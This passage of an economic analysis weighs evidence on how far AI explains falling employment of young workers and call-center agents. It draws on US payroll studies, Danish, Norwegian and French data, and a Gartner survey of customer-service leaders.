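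Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in the two most exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had grown as fast as in the other three. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

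The gap came from less hiring. The share of young workers leaving exposed occupations fell at least as much as the share leaving the least exposed ones. Base pay changed little in the payroll records.

The 19% covers accountants, programmers and many other occupations, so it is not an estimate for call centers. The researchers list customer support among the occupations with substantial declines for young workers but show the size of its decline only in a chart.

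They also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not consistently in those where people mostly use it to improve their own work. Customer service is in the first group in the more recent data. This supports the view that AI is at least part of the cause, although what people ask one chatbot to do is only a rough guide to what employers automate.

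### Comparing workers within the same company

A company with falling sales might stop hiring young office workers for reasons unrelated to AI. To account for this, the researchers compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company in the same month. If the company cuts hiring equally across all jobs, the comparison shows no effect from AI.

In earlier versions of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within companies and found a relative decline for young workers of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. In the August 2026 revision, they improved how they match occupations across datasets and fill in missing ones. The comparisons within companies still show a relative decline, but the results now vary more with the choice of sample and method. The researchers therefore emphasize the simpler figure of 19%, which doesn't correct for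 differences between companies.

ADP's clients also differ from the rest of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment at these companies grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. In a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points and could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The government also changed how it weights the survey, which may explain some of the difference, but other employers may have hired some of the young people that ADP's clients did not.

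### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet proposed interest rates as another explanation. American rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation had been to earlier rate changes, and the gap hardly changed. It also kept growing long after rates peaked. The adjustment may not capture the full effect of rates, because it relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

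Pandemic hiring explains more of the decline. In 2020, employment held up much better in exposed occupations than in others, many of which people could not do from home. The relative position of young workers in exposed occupations improved by about 13 percentage points and then fell by about 30. By November 2022 the fall had roughly cancelled the earlier gain, so the remaining 17 points need a different explanation.

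The strongest objection concerns education. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and many young graduates studied during school and university closures. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 percentage points. This adjustment may remove some of the true effect of AI, since language models are good at textbook knowledge. The objection is weaker for call centers, because a similar gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, and there it extends to workers up to age 30.

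Companies may also have moved the work abroad, or remote work may have made beginners harder to train. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. They used online profiles and job postings, but the payroll data still show a gap after a similar adjustment. The gap also appears in jobs that people must do on site, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring can't be the only cause. This is weak evidence about call centers, though, because companies can easily move that work to another country.

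### Evidence from Europe

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots changed workers' pay and hours by less than 1%, a result that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also note in their review. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to government records of pay and working hours. Chatbot users saved only about 3% of their time.

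This is good evidence that giving employees a chatbot did not quickly change their jobs, but much weaker evidence about companies that buy software to answer customers directly, because that software can replace workers who never used a chatbot. The data also end before most companies had AI agents that could issue refunds or change bookings.

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernaes and Kostøl, 2026), which uses Norwegian data to February 2026, found similarly small differences. Private-sector employment had grown 0.1% since October 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 0.3% in the least exposed. Like the Danish study, it doesn't isolate call centers, so gains in other exposed occupations could hide call center losses.

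France looks more like the US. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. They also found that fewer people were leaving their jobs, and that total employment was not clearly different at companies that used AI intensively. France's strong labor protections give companies another reason to adjust by hiring less.

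### What service managers report

In a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders, 21% said their organizations had cut support agents because of AI (Gibson 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*). Those organizations cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce over the previous 18 months.

Multiplying the two gives an average cut of about 3.5% across everyone who answered. This average gives a company with 50 agents the same weight as one with 5,000. It leaves out any growth at the other companies and may miss losses at the outsourcing firms that work for them. Managers may also credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway, because investing in AI sounds better than having too few customers.

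Most companies avoided layoffs. In the same survey, 45% reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving agents to other departments, and only 20% used forced reductions. More than half had hired specialists to support their AI projects, but probably few of the people who lost the chance to become agents got these technical jobs.

In the survey, 7% of companies had already rehired people after earlier cuts, and another 11% planned to within 18 months. Gartner has forecast that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. If the 7% all belong to the 21% that cut because of AI, a third of those companies have already rehired, and the forecast could easily come true. But a company that cuts 500 agents and rehires 20 would also count, so the forecast is a poor guide to how many of the lost jobs will return.

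### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Offshoring may explain much of the American decline, but not the worldwide decline, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila still counts in the worldwide total. A general slowdown in office hiring is also a poor explanation, at least in middle-income countries, where other white-collar employment kept growing. Better apps and websites could have reduced the need for calls without any language models, but they were already spreading before 2023, when call center employment was still rising.

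AI is therefore probably the largest single cause of the worldwide decline. It accounts for perhaps half or more of the 5.3% drop, or very roughly half a million jobs. The Gartner survey suggests a loss of similar size, but it covers different companies and a shorter period, so the similarity could be a coincidence. In the US, AI's share of the decline is probably smaller, though the available data can't separate the effects of automation and offshoring.

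This guess counts only the decline from the peak. AI's effect could be considerably larger, because call center employment had grown for more than a decade and might have kept growing without AI. The research firm Cavell estimates that automation will prevent 1.9 million new agent jobs by 2029. It still expects the number of agents to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million, which doesn't fit well with Revelio Labs' finding that employment is already falling.

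The decline is also much smaller than the disappearance of customer support jobs that Sam Altman described in 2025. In May 2026, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would displace jobs in general, according to Sellers. At 2.2% a year, call center employment would take about 30 years to halve. It will probably fall faster, since today's software is much better than what most companies used in 2024. Employment also responds with a delay, because companies need time to connect new software to their systems and many have multiyear contracts with outsourcing firms.
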